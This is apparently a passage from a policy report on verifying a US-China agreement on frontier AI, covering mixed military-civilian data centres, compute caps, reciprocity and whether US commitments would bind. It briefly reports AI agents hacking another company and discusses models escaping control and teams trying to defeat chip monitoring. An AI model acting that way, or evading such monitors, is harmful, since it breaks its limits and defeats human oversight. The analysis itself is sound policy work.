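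During Trump's first term, American officials cited military-civil fusion to justify restrictions on visas and investment, and Beijing stopped using the phrase. According to *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2026), an essay in The Diplomat, Xi seems to have last used it in public in 2019, and the national five-year plans of 2021 and 2026 do not contain it. But it remained in the Party's charter after the 2022 revision, and Shandong's fusion office was still operating in 2025. A laboratory in Qingdao that the Chinese navy shares with civilian scientists dropped the phrase from its name but continued its research into undersea warfare.

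The 2026 plan has a chapter on "integrated national strategies and strategic capabilities". *China Pursues 'National Strategic Integration' for its Centenary Goals*, published by the Indian defence institute IDSA, describes this concept as the successor to military-civil fusion. In *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*, K. Tristan Tang treats the chapter as fusion under another name. In the chapter, Beijing promises better "green channels" to bring civilian technology into the armed forces faster, which Tang takes as a sign that the ordinary channels still work badly.

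A treaty therefore could not safely rely on labels to decide which AI sites are military. A government that let a naval laboratory change its name to avoid foreign attention could let a data centre do the same.

### How far fusion works in practice

In *Red Lines*, a CNAS report published in June, Remler (2026) writes that Chinese companies have neither the legal grounds nor the political freedom to refuse the Party's requests. He cites the 2017 National Intelligence Law, which obliges all organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work. He concedes that "practical friction" slows the military's adoption of civilian AI.

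In 2021, CNAS found much more friction and called fusion "primarily aspirational". State-owned arms manufacturers protected their monopolies, private companies struggled with licences and secrecy rules, and civilian customers often paid better. Beijing also seemed to rely more on incentives than on coercion. But Elsa Kania, who co-wrote that study, told a US congressional commission two years later that fusion mattered and might have a particular impact in fields such as AI (*The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, 2023). These findings are compatible, because the Party may be able to compel any company and still seldom do it.

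Contract records give a better idea of what the People's Liberation Army (PLA) buys. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, draws on 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. It analyses the 338 organisations that won at least two of them. Nearly three-quarters were firms that reported no state ownership, and these won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions. But 11 of the 15 most successful bidders were still state-owned companies or defence-linked research institutions.

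### Evidence about the leading AI companies

Most of these contractors would matter little to an agreement on frontier AI, which would mainly concern the few companies that train the largest models. But Remler reports that the PLA is increasingly adopting models from Alibaba and DeepSeek, and that some units have begun using them for intelligence work. Beihang University, a research partner of the PLA, has filed patents on using DeepSeek to improve the decisions of drone swarms. Remler concludes that Chinese AI developers are "increasingly implicated" in military-civil fusion.

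This evidence is weaker than it looks because both companies publish their model weights. Beihang could have downloaded a DeepSeek model without the company's help. If a military unit runs Alibaba's model on its own computers, Alibaba's data centres may host no defence work. An inspector would need to know whether defence work and frontier training share chips, and there is little public evidence on this.

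American blacklists do not settle the question either. On 8 June 2026, the Pentagon announced that it had added Alibaba to its list of "Chinese military companies", which now has 188 entries. *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department* (Tang, 2026) reports that the grounds were alleged affiliation with the commission that manages state assets and with the industry ministry. Alibaba replied in court that it had no relationship with the commission, held no military licence and dealt with the ministry only because every company in China must, arguing that "a regulator is not an affiliate". A spokesperson also denied that Alibaba was part of "any military-civil fusion strategy", according to CBS News' *Alibaba sues Pentagon over blacklist designation*. Baidu, also on the list, said there was no basis for including it.

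Alibaba won a ruling in October, but only against a rule that penalised Pentagon contractors for using the same lobbyists as the company (*China's Alibaba wins court ruling over Pentagon ban*, 2026). Alibaba's listing remained in place. DJI, a Chinese drone maker, lost its case against the Pentagon in 2025 and has appealed.

The Pentagon's test would be useless in a treaty, whatever the courts decide. China's industry ministry regulates civilian companies and also handles the daily work of hosting chemical weapons inspectors. If its oversight made a site military, China would have no civilian AI sites to declare. Alibaba's denial doesn't rule out military use of its chips either, since a company without a military licence could still have a defence customer that rents them through a reseller.

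### Why a mixed site is hard to declare

A treaty that covered only civilian data centres would require each government to classify its sites as civilian or military before inspections could begin. A data centre in a bunker under a naval base is easy to classify, but a cloud provider may rent the same chips to a bank and then to a naval institute on the same day.

If Beijing declares an AI facility that serves a defence customer, it reveals a possible target, as with any declared site, and inspectors may learn who the customer is and when it is busiest. Washington might also use the inspection to support sanctions, because an inspector's record of a naval tenant would be much stronger evidence than Alibaba's dealings with a ministry. China's secrecy laws give the company's staff another reason to keep quiet.

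If Beijing exempts a large computing cluster from inspection, a forbidden training run could take place there unobserved, and American officials are unlikely to accept that risk on trust. Military-civil fusion also gives Beijing a plausible reason to claim a defence role for almost any site, so the exemptions could spread until the treaty covered very little.

In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun Chenghao (2026), a scholar at Tsinghua University, writes that nuclear weapons and "other key strategic capabilities" are so sensitive that mutual transparency will be difficult in the near term, and that verification problems and a lack of trust make arms control talks even harder. On military questions, he would build on agreed principles, such as human control of nuclear weapons, without rushing into substantive military talks or technical cooperation.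 Meanwhile, the two countries could work on less sensitive subjects, including, in his view, the risk of losing control of advanced AI.

Sun writes about nuclear weapons and AI's place in their command systems. He does not discuss data centres, but his reasoning would apply to them if Beijing came to regard frontier AI as a strategic capability. His division between military and civilian subjects is also hard to maintain for the risk of losing control of AI. A model that might escape its developers' control is just as dangerous whether it was trained for a bank or a navy, and checking for that danger could require inspectors to enter a building used for both civilian and military work.

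### The same test applied to the United States

American AI companies hold defence contracts too. Remler cites reports that Anthropic's Claude models assisted with targeting in Iran in 2026, when American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign. Washington would presumably be reluctant to show Chinese inspectors any data centre that supported such work. According to CNAS, Chinese experts also apply the term "military-civil fusion" to the American system and consider the United States the most fused country.

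American companies have more freedom than Chinese ones to refuse military work. They can turn down a contract or take the government to court, and even Alibaba has won a case against the Pentagon in an American court. A Chinese company's promise to keep a data centre civilian is less reliable if the Party can later overrule it. But this difference mainly affects what might happen after an inspection. During the inspection, a data centre with a defence customer poses the same problem whether or not the company chose to serve that customer.

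China has also made its military-civil fusion policy harder to follow by dropping the phrase from public documents. Some of its defence work is still visible, though, since CSET based its study on notices the PLA published.

### A data centre with one defence tenant

An invented example shows what the possible remedies could achieve. A commercial data centre in China has 10,000 H100-equivalents, and a naval institute rents 500 of them, in a separate hall, to analyse sonar recordings. A treaty bans training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a hundred times the ceiling in MIRI's draft. By MIRI's figures, one H100-equivalent performs about 3.1 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in a year, so a run at the limit would take about 3,200 chips a year.

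| Space closed to inspectors | Uninspected chips | Time to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| The whole building | 10,000 | About 4 months |
| The naval hall | 500 | More than 6 years |
| Forty such halls, linked together | 20,000 | About 2 months |

Exempting the whole building would leave Washington facing an obvious loophole. If the treaty exempted only the hall and capped it at 500 chips, a forbidden training run there would take so long that it would hardly be worth starting. The navy might lose little under the cap, because using a finished model generally takes far fewer chips than training a frontier one. Remler thinks compressed versions of Alibaba's or DeepSeek's models could plausibly run on military hardware in the field.

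The cap would have to cover all of the country's exempted chips together, since linking many small halls would restore the loophole. It would also work only with a fairly high limit on training, because a lower limit reduces the number of chips that can safely be exempted for military use. Under MIRI's ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the 500 naval chips could complete a forbidden run in just over three weeks.

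Inspectors could check the cap without entering the hall. Five hundred H100-equivalents draw about half a megawatt, so a meter on the power supply would reveal a large expansion. The power limit would need regular revision as chips became more efficient. Inspectors could also look for high-speed cables connecting the hall to the rest of the building. These checks resemble the perimeter monitoring of missile factories under the 1987 treaty.

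Elsewhere in the building, managed access would let the company hide secrets unrelated to the treaty, as at a chemical plant. It could cover screens, remove customers' names and keep inspectors away from stored data. The treaty could also let banks and hospitals have closed halls, within the same cap, so that a closed hall would not reveal the navy's presence. But managed access would fail if the navy wanted to train its own frontier model, because keeping that secret would mean hiding the activity the treaty restricted.

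Another remedy is to check the chips rather than what they are used for. Inspectors, or mechanisms built into the chips, would verify how many chips there were and whether any group of them had exceeded the training limit. Nobody would have to identify the customer or decide whether the building was civilian. Beijing would still have to include military chips in the count, and it may not want Washington to know how many it has. A count alone would also not reveal a forbidden training run.

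The cap on the naval hall would require the company to keep the institute's work on the same 500 chips, even when thousands of others stood idle next door. Cloud providers make money by avoiding such waste, and fusion encourages the armed forces to share civilian resources. Beijing would therefore have to reverse part of its policy in the data centres large enough for frontier training. It could keep the policy almost everywhere else, because most of the 1,560 organisations that won the PLA's AI contracts presumably own no cluster of that size.

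## Reciprocity in rules and access

Beijing would hardly accept power meters and restricted halls in Chinese data centres if American ones, which also have defence customers, stayed exempt. Reciprocity usually means that each side accepts the same rules and gives the same access it receives. People also use the word for a similar burden on each side or for joint authorship of the standards, and an agreement can provide one of these kinds of equality without another.

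### Four kinds of equality

The same rules may burden China and the United States very differently. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed obligations for developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 30% of the threshold amount of computation. If both countries adopted the test, a Chinese developer that used as little computation could stay exempt while the rule bound its American rivals.

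Even if the US and China adopted the same rules, they would not have the same access to each other's models. Suppose both governments forbid the release of any model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. American testers can download a Chinese model with published weights and check it. In testimony to Congress, Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, said that the US government's testing centre would evaluate AI from adversary nations as well as American models. Chinese testers cannot download Mythos, one of Anthropic's most advanced models, because the company keeps its weights private. Stan (2026), in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos*, reports that Beijing privately fears Mythos while promoting open AI internationally.

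Placing a similar burden on both countries may require different rules for each. An agreement could require Chinese laboratories to wait for a test result before publishing weights, and American laboratories to give foreign testers supervised use of closed models. Each side would give up something it values, though nobody could measure whether the two sacrifices were equal.

A regime can apply the same rules to everyone even if only one country wrote them. The American audit board inspects accounting firms in many countries besides China, but Congress alone set the terms. China did help negotiate the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives every member the same duties, but the inspections are uneven. China has received the most because it has the most declared plants.

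### The terms of 30 August

On 30 August 2026, a few weeks before Xi's visit to Washington, the state broadcaster CCTV published a post entitled "Anthropic Has Contracted the American Disease" on its social media account Yuyuan Tantian. The post listed two conditions for AI talks, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). First, the participants must jointly draw the line between "genuine security threats and mere technological competition". Second, before any "substantive" discussion, the United States must prove that the same safety, disclosure and audit rules bind its own companies.

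The second condition is more specific in the translation quoted in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a think tank. The writers asked whether Washington shouldn't first investigate companies such as Anthropic, disclose what their "identification mechanisms" are for and how they work, and require outside audits. These mechanisms are probably Anthropic's attempts to identify users in China. Zhang's *Two visions of global governance in the age of AI* (2026) mentions reports that the company had experimented with this in its coding assistant, Claude Code. Yuyuan Tantian (2026) opens its attack with a Chinese industry ministry's warning that Claude Code could send users' location and identity to remote servers without their consent. Part of the demand therefore concerns the surveillance of Chinese customers, which has little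 to do with catastrophic risk.

The Center for American Progress also quotes a Chinese proposal, apparently from the same post, for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that "could genuinely cause serious harm". This is the closest the terms come to verification. The phrase leaves open whether Chinese and American testers would examine the same model together, which would be far more intrusive, or each test their own country's models by a shared method. The idea has some support elsewhere in China. AI Safety in China describes a World Internet Conference report that proposes shared evaluation tools and testing platforms for early warning across borders. The conference has close ties to the cyberspace regulator.

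The post carries some official weight, but much less than a ministry's statement. Bloomberg describes the account as a frequent outlet for official policy thinking, but such accounts have more freedom than the broadcaster's main channels, and the authorities can disown them if a post causes trouble. Conditions had also appeared in a more authoritative source, a *People's Daily* commentary of 1 June described in Trivium China's *US-China AI safety talk comes with conditions* (2026).

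The underlying grievance has official backing. On 9 September, the commerce ministry accused Washington of a "clear double standard" over distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The demand for audits shows less sign of such backing. When the foreign ministry answered Amodei on 14 September, it condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", but the quoted part of its rebuke contains no conditions (Lim, 2026, *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*). Chinese officials attended the first AI session later that month, though there is no sign that Washington had done anything in the meantime to meet Yuyuan Tantian's terms. Either Beijing did not count the session as "substantive" or the terms were an opening position.

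### Cai Cuihong's three principles

Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, had published calmer terms on 14 May, during Trump's visit to Beijing. In *Shared safety responsibility*, Cai (2026) argues that competition may leave both China and the United States less secure unless they adopt common guardrails, which should rest on reciprocity, boundaries and openness.

Under reciprocity, Cai would have the two governments exchange views on incident reporting, model evaluation methods, and red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses). But in her view China would not accept "being folded passively" into review or compliance frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US", as quoted by AI Safety in China. She objects to the US writing such frameworks alone and does not reject outside review as such, but exchanging views on how to test a model is much less than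 letting foreigners test one.

Her second principle limits cooperation to high-risk matters such as cyberattacks, loss of control and nuclear command. She warns against using AI security to justify restrictions on civilian AI, open-source models or cloud services. This could rule out a register of every large data centre, since most provide cloud services. Her third principle, openness, means that a few technological powers should not govern AI as a closed club. A purely bilateral inspection agreement could therefore satisfy her first principle but break her third.

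Cai does not speak for the government. Her article and the August post differ greatly in tone, but they agree that Washington should not write the rules alone.

### Whether American companies already face the rules

The Center for American Progress replied in September that Yuyuan Tantian's second demand was "mostly already achieved". It cited export controls that had taken Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, investigations of OpenAI by state attorneys general, and an Illinois law that requires independent audits.

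The export controls are poor evidence of equal treatment. The Commerce Department's June order restrained an American company, but it was meant to keep the models from anyone outside the United States (Fortune, 2026). Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI*, compare the order to Cold War tactics and explain that Anthropic withdrew the models worldwide because it could not practically verify its users' nationality. Washington lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile, which also raises doubt about whether any American promise would last.

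The Illinois audits are better evidence because companies cannot decline them. CSIS's *Illinois Mandates Third-Party Audits of Frontier Labs* describes the law as a mandate, whereas federal testing in 2025 was voluntary, and Clark told Congress that Anthropic kept "full autonomy over when and whether to release" its models. But the Illinois audits begin only in January 2028, sixteen months after the post appeared, and a state law is not a commitment by the United States to Beijing.

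The rest of the demand was largely unmet. The federal government had begun to review new models under a secret framework, and the Center for American Progress was among the organisations asking it to publish that framework. The Center also conceded that nobody outside the government knew whether federal officials were investigating OpenAI. Its reply does not cover identification mechanisms, and a Chinese customer could not learn from an audit of dangerous capabilities what Claude Code sends back to Anthropic. "Partly under way" would have been a fairer description than "mostly already achieved".

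The think tank is more persuasive when it compares how Washington treats the two countries' companies. The secret framework exempts Chinese open-weight models, so in the United States they face fewer restrictions than leading American models do. If both countries required developers to publish safety results before release, Chinese developers would have to change their practice for almost every model. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It could match published safety results to only 31, and only nine had results at or before launch. The companies may have run other tests in private.

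### Why equal terms might help

Beijing suspects that American safety rules are a way of holding China back. A rule that burdened American companies as much as Chinese ones would serve that purpose poorly, so if Washington accepted one, Beijing would have some evidence that the Americans really feared the dangers of AI. Chinese leaders could also present the agreement at home as a bargain between equals.

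Equal access would give China information it cannot easily get now. According to Bloomberg, Chinese officials worry that someone could use a model like Mythos as a weapon against their country, and they ask why Anthropic denies them ordinary use of it. Supervised tests would let them judge the danger themselves.

Reciprocity may also discourage excessive demands, because each government has to accept the same inspections it asks of the other. This is why the United States backed away from its 1984 proposal for chemical weapons inspections once Moscow had accepted it. An American negotiator who asked to read a Chinese laboratory's training records would have to consider allowing Chinese engineers to read Anthropic's.

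However, equal terms would not reduce what China exposes. An American inspector in a Chinese data centre would see the same chips whether or not Chinese inspectors could visit American data centres. Reciprocity gives China something in return and removes the humiliation of being inspected by a country that refuses inspection itself, but it does not address espionage or smuggled chips.

### Unequal gains, different models and delay

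Equal access can produce unequal gains when one side leads. If ten Chinese engineers spent a week in a leading American laboratory while ten Americans visited a Chinese one, the Chinese would probably learn more about building better models. The Americans might learn more about how well Huawei's chips work, so each government could feel that it got the worse deal. Washington may well object more strongly than Beijing. Even the Center for American Progress, which wants both countries to publish their research on controlling AI, defends American vigilance over proprietary technology.

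Narrower access would expose less, since testers could submit questions to a model and receive its answers without seeing the weights or the code. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends exchanging testing protocols and red-teaming techniques, which reveal less about how a company trains its models. But a government that receives a testing method still doesn't know whether the other side has used it.

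Another objection is that identical checks make little sense when the leading American models are closed and the best-known Chinese ones are open. Anyone can test an open model after release, but its developer cannot recall the copies, so a useful check must come before release. The developer of a closed model can withdraw it later, but outsiders can test it only with the developer's cooperation. Yao (2026), also at Fudan, argues that the White House framework treats the two kinds differently partly because this is easier to administer, and partly because of commercial rivalry and the "China threat" narrative. He doubts that the United States will have a unified system soon.

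Beijing could complain about a double standard whether Washington exempted Chinese models or subjected them to American procedures. A better standard would be equal assurance, under which each side gets evidence of similar quality about the other's models, even if the procedures differ. Negotiators would have to judge whether two kinds of evidence were equally good, and they could argue about it for years.

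The demand for reciprocity may also be a way to delay. Yuyuan Tantian wanted the United States to provide proof first, but the published terms do not define how much proof would be enough. If the two sides drew the line between security and competition jointly, each could veto where it lies. The Center for American Progress concedes that there will always be ways to avoid agreeing on a definition, but still recommends starting with a narrow one. China's attendance in September suggests that the terms were not only an excuse, though attending talks commits it to little. Simultaneous steps would test Beijing's intentions better. If each government opened one unreleased model to the other's testers on the same day, China could no longer object that Washington had to go first.

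Reciprocity can also take the form of retaliation, which teaches neither government anything about the other's laboratories. An article from Tsinghua University's centre for international security (CISS) describes a series of retaliatory measures. American officials considered extra security reviews of Chinese models, while Alibaba banned Claude internally after China's vulnerability database listed a flaw in it as a planted backdoor. The article warns that such exchanges could escalate and damage the dialogue.

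### Whether China would insist on it

China accepted nuclear safeguards and opened audit files without reciprocity, so reciprocity is not strictly necessary. But the safeguards favoured China, and it opened the files under a threat that has no equivalent in AI today. Without such an advantage or threat, Beijing would probably insist on some form of equality before admitting anyone to a frontier laboratory.

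Reciprocity is not sufficient either. China has refused nuclear arms talks with the United States and Russia because its arsenal is much smaller, and applying the same rules to all three would not close that gap. It could refuse talks about chips for a similar reason. China and the United States also lack the institutions that the Asia Society considers necessary for a serious agreement, and equal terms would not create them.

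Beijing probably cares more about some of the four kinds of equality than others. Cai and Yuyuan Tantian both object to rules that Americans have written alone, and Lim describes China as wanting an equal seat where countries set AI standards. Writing the rules jointly would also be easier for Washington than opening its laboratories, although it would have to accept some wording it disliked. In the test-ban talks, China won a change of four votes in the majority needed to launch an inspection, then signed a treaty under which inspectors could go to Lop Nur against its wishes.

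## Binding commitments by the United States

Binding participation concerns how hard it is for a government to abandon a deal, which is a separate question from whether the terms are reciprocal. An agreement that treats both countries equally when they sign it may still collapse when the next American president takes office. Yuyuan Tantian demanded proof that American rules bind American companies, but Washington may still be free to repeal such rules.

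The case for insisting on binding American participation has three steps:

1. Verification costs China something it cannot take back.
2. What China gets in return depends on American restraint that lasts for years.
3. China should therefore accept verification only with good assurance that the restraint will last.

Most intrusive checks would give the United States information that it would keep after leaving the agreement, such as where China's data centres are and how often Huawei's chips fail. Some of this knowledge would go out of date as companies replaced their chips, but the buildings would stay where they are. China would also keep some benefits if Washington left. With equal access, it would learn about American laboratories from the first visit, and even a few years of American restraint would be worth something.

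The conclusion is therefore too strong as it stands, and the earlier model of China's choice can show how much assurance Beijing would need. Let *p* be the chance that American restraint lasts. China suffers the exposure *e* either way, but it gives up catching up (*d*) and escapes the danger only if the restraint lasts. It should accept when

*e* < *p*[*c*(*w* + *L*) − *d*].

This example keeps *w* = 0.25 and *L* = 1 and splits the earlier combined cost evenly, so *e* and *d* are both 0.05. If Beijing puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%, a 25% chance that Washington keeps its word is enough. At 10%, Beijing needs a 67% chance, and at 8%, it needs certainty. Binding participation therefore matters most to a moderately worried government, since a badly frightened one would accept an unreliable commitment and an unworried one would refuse even a perfect guarantee.

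### What could bind Washington

| Instrument | How it begins | How it ends | What Beijing could observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratified treaty | Two-thirds of voting senators approve, then the president ratifies | Withdrawal, usually after months of notice | The formal notice, and the results of inspections |
| Statute | Both houses of Congress pass it and the president signs | Repeal, expiry or a president who does not enforce it | The published text and the enforcement record |
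| Executive agreement | The president or his officials agree to it | A later president drops it | Official statements and American conduct |
| Company commitments | Companies sign a pledge | A company changes its mind | Whatever companies and auditors publish |
| Technical lock-in | Engineers install monitoring or limits in the hardware | The owner removes or bypasses them | A lost signal or a broken seal |

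A treaty is the hardest kind of binding commitment for the United States to make, as the Senate's rejection of the nuclear test ban in 1999 showed, but it is fairly easy to leave. The Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Soviet missile defences, in 1972. George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice in December 2001, and the United States left the following June without a vote in Congress. Beijing benefited from the same presidential power when Jimmy Carter, after recognising the People's Republic, ended the American defence treaty with Taiwan on his own authority. Members of Congress sued, but the Supreme Court dismissed the case.

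Congress can try to make withdrawal from a treaty harder. In 2023, it barred presidents from leaving NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or a new act of Congress. It could pass a similar law for an AI treaty, though a future president might argue that Congress has no power to prevent withdrawal.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran comes closer to what Beijing would fear. Iran limited its uranium enrichment and accepted wider inspections in return for sanctions relief. Barack Obama did not submit the deal to the Senate as a treaty, and Donald Trump withdrew the United States from it in May 2018, while the IAEA was reporting that Iran was keeping its commitments. By then, Iran had already shown inspectors its facilities. China was a party to the deal, so its diplomats saw this firsthand.

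American commitments sometimes last. The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2023, under presidents of both parties. However, that treaty had broad domestic support, and the weapons had lost most of their military value. Limits on AI lack such support, and AI remains militarily valuable.

A statute is easier to pass than a treaty and harder to abandon than an executive agreement. The 2020 law that opened Chinese audit files to American inspectors has survived two changes of president. But a statute works only if the president enforces it. In 2024, Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or face a ban, and the Supreme Court upheld the law. Trump nevertheless told the Justice Department not to enforce it for most of 2025. Beijing had no reason to object, but a president could suspend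 a limit on American AI developers in the same way.

Presidents like executive agreements because they avoid Congress. After the United States withdrew from the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade deal among 12 countries, Joe Biden replaced it with a looser arrangement. Fortune (2023) explained that calling it a "framework" let him bypass Congress. His main domestic measure on AI, a 2023 executive order, had an equally weak legal basis. In July 2024, the White House (2024) reported that federal agencies had completed every task due within 270 days, and that Apple had joined 15 other companies in making voluntary safety commitments. Donald Trump revoked the order less than six months later. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policies, now lists it as defunct.

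Short-lived deals can still work when each side can undo its own concession. Under the 2025 trade truce, Washington suspended some tariffs on Chinese goods only until 10 November 2026, according to an American fact sheet reproduced by Tracking People's Daily. If China had broken the deal, Washington could have restored the tariffs, and China could have responded in kind. But if China let inspectors into a data centre, it could not undo that concession, because it could not make what they had seen secret again.

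With technical lock-in, equipment would provide part of the assurance. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* lists claims that a data centre might one day prove, such as that its chips are only running finished models or that a training run uses agreed code and data. Amodo, an engineering firm with a commercial interest in the idea, is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Devices on the network cables record what passes between the chips, and a checker repeats some of the computation to see whether the results match. A president who wanted to leave the agreement could order engineers to unplug such devices, but Beijing would know almost at once. Chips that stopped working without regular permission from both governments would bind Washington more tightly, but few presidents would accept them because China could then switch off American data centres.

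### The American position at the end of 2026

The obstacle for now is that the Trump administration does not want to bind itself. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle SI", meaning super intelligence. Opposition to "globalist regulation" alone could leave room for a deal between two governments outside any global body, but opposition to "anything to control and stifle SI" leaves very little.

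Trump had taken a similar position in September. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted his call to leave AI "exactly where it is" with Xi's position. Trump also said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, the website ChinaTechNews reported in November.

Bessent gave a different reason on 8 September. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, as quoted by the Center for American Progress. If that is the whole reason, a credible Chinese commitment should remove it. But his other remarks suggest that Washington means to win a contest with China. In June, he described China getting ahead as America's biggest risk in AI (Seth (2026), *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September, he said that nothing else would matter if China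 pulled away (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026)).

The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reported that Bessent had said in May that he did not think the two countries would be discussing AI if China were leading. Beijing could reasonably ask whether an agreement made on that basis would survive if the United States lost its lead. The administration does want some cooperation. A week after Bessent's remark about pausing, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that Washington was ready to talk about common dangers, though such talks would not commit it to anything.

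### The White House accord and the state laws

At home, the administration prefers voluntary commitments to regulation. On 29 September 2026, it launched an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

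The accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce plans for technical controls by the end of the month. They also promised to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim for an independent board committee to meet by then. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that calls the accord "nonbinding".

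These promises go further than any American companies had made before, and published audits would give Beijing something to examine. But the companies made them to the White House, which can waive them without telling China.

State laws bind companies more firmly. The Illinois audits are due in 2028. California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and starting in January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours. No president can repeal these laws, so they may well outlast the accord. But Congress can override them, and the US Constitution forbids states to make treaties, so Illinois could not promise Beijing that it would keep its audits.

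### Pressure for a way to slow down

Many people who build frontier AI want Washington to go further. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a total that later passed 1,300. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, and Amodei of Anthropic. They warn that AI may soon automate AI research and speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They say that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to coordinate a slowdown across the whole frontier. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

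The letter asks for the means to slow down, not for a slowdown, which probably made it easier to sign. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and Anthropic said the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". Neither company adopted a formal pause, but according to the Center for American Progress, both stopped training their new models after the hacking incidents in July, then largely resumed once they had strengthened their safeguards.

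Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, responded on television in September that worried companies could stop by themselves and did not need anyone to force them, the Chinese news site ifeng reported in *白宫反问AI公司* (2026). This misses the signatories' point about competition. It also seems inconsistent with Bessent's remark, which treats pressure from a rival as a sufficient reason for a country not to stop, because Kratsios does not extend that reasoning to companies under the same pressure.

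### Each government waits for the other

Bessent says that China would not pause, and Chinese commentators say that Washington must first show that its rules bind its own companies. Each side can keep citing the other's position as a reason to refuse, even if both governments would prefer a mutual limit to a race.

Verification and binding commitments can overcome a refusal only if it is conditional, meaning that the government would accept a limit if it knew the other side was keeping it. Outsiders struggle to tell whether a refusal is conditional, because a government determined to race regardless has a strong incentive to blame its rival. The Center for American Progress acknowledges this uncertainty in Bessent's case, saying that Chinese cooperation might or might not change the American calculation.

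Bessent's claim about China is also a forecast. In September, the Chinese foreign ministry avoided the question of a slowdown without rejecting one, and there is no public sign that Washington has proposed a verified mutual pause. The easiest way to test the claim would be to ask China outright, as the Center for American Progress recommended American officials do after briefing their Chinese counterparts on the July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. A public offer to accept a specific limit if China accepted the same limit and the same checks would be a stronger test, because a Chinese refusal would also be public.

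Congress could go further by passing a statute that would take effect only once China had accepted equivalent duties. American companies would give up nothing until then, and Beijing could read the terms before deciding. The law would still depend on a president willing to sign it and, once it took effect, on a president willing to enforce it.

Joint work on verification tools would require less political courage. Amodo describes a start-up, Lucid Computing, that is testing monitoring methods on racks of H100 servers while a government-funded team tries to defeat them. The team controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes. Chinese engineers could try to defeat the same methods, or run a parallel trial on Huawei chips, without opening a working data centre to anyone. Each government would get a better idea of whether it could detect cheating by the other, without having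 to accept a limit.

### Whether American doubts carry the same weight

Washington has its own reasons to distrust Chinese promises. In 2015, Xi and Obama agreed that neither government would knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets, and American officials later accused China of breaking the agreement. China has no opposition party, independent court or free press that could expose a violation or make the Party keep its promises. Its leaders could also leave an agreement as abruptly as an American president could, and with less public debate beforehand.

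Americans worry most that China would stay in an agreement and cheat in secret, which verification is meant to detect. The Chinese worry considered here is that the United States would leave openly and lawfully. Inspectors cannot prevent a lawful withdrawal, so in that respect the Chinese worry is harder to address, although American doubts about hidden data centres will remain serious while detection is poor.

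If American developers waited at a common ceiling while Chinese developers caught up, the United States would also lose a lead that it could not recover if China then withdrew. Both governments therefore have an interest in a long notice period for withdrawal, during which the limit and the inspections stay in force. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required six months' notice, about twice the 93 days by which the best open Chinese model trailed the best American models in early December.

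## Verification under the United Nations

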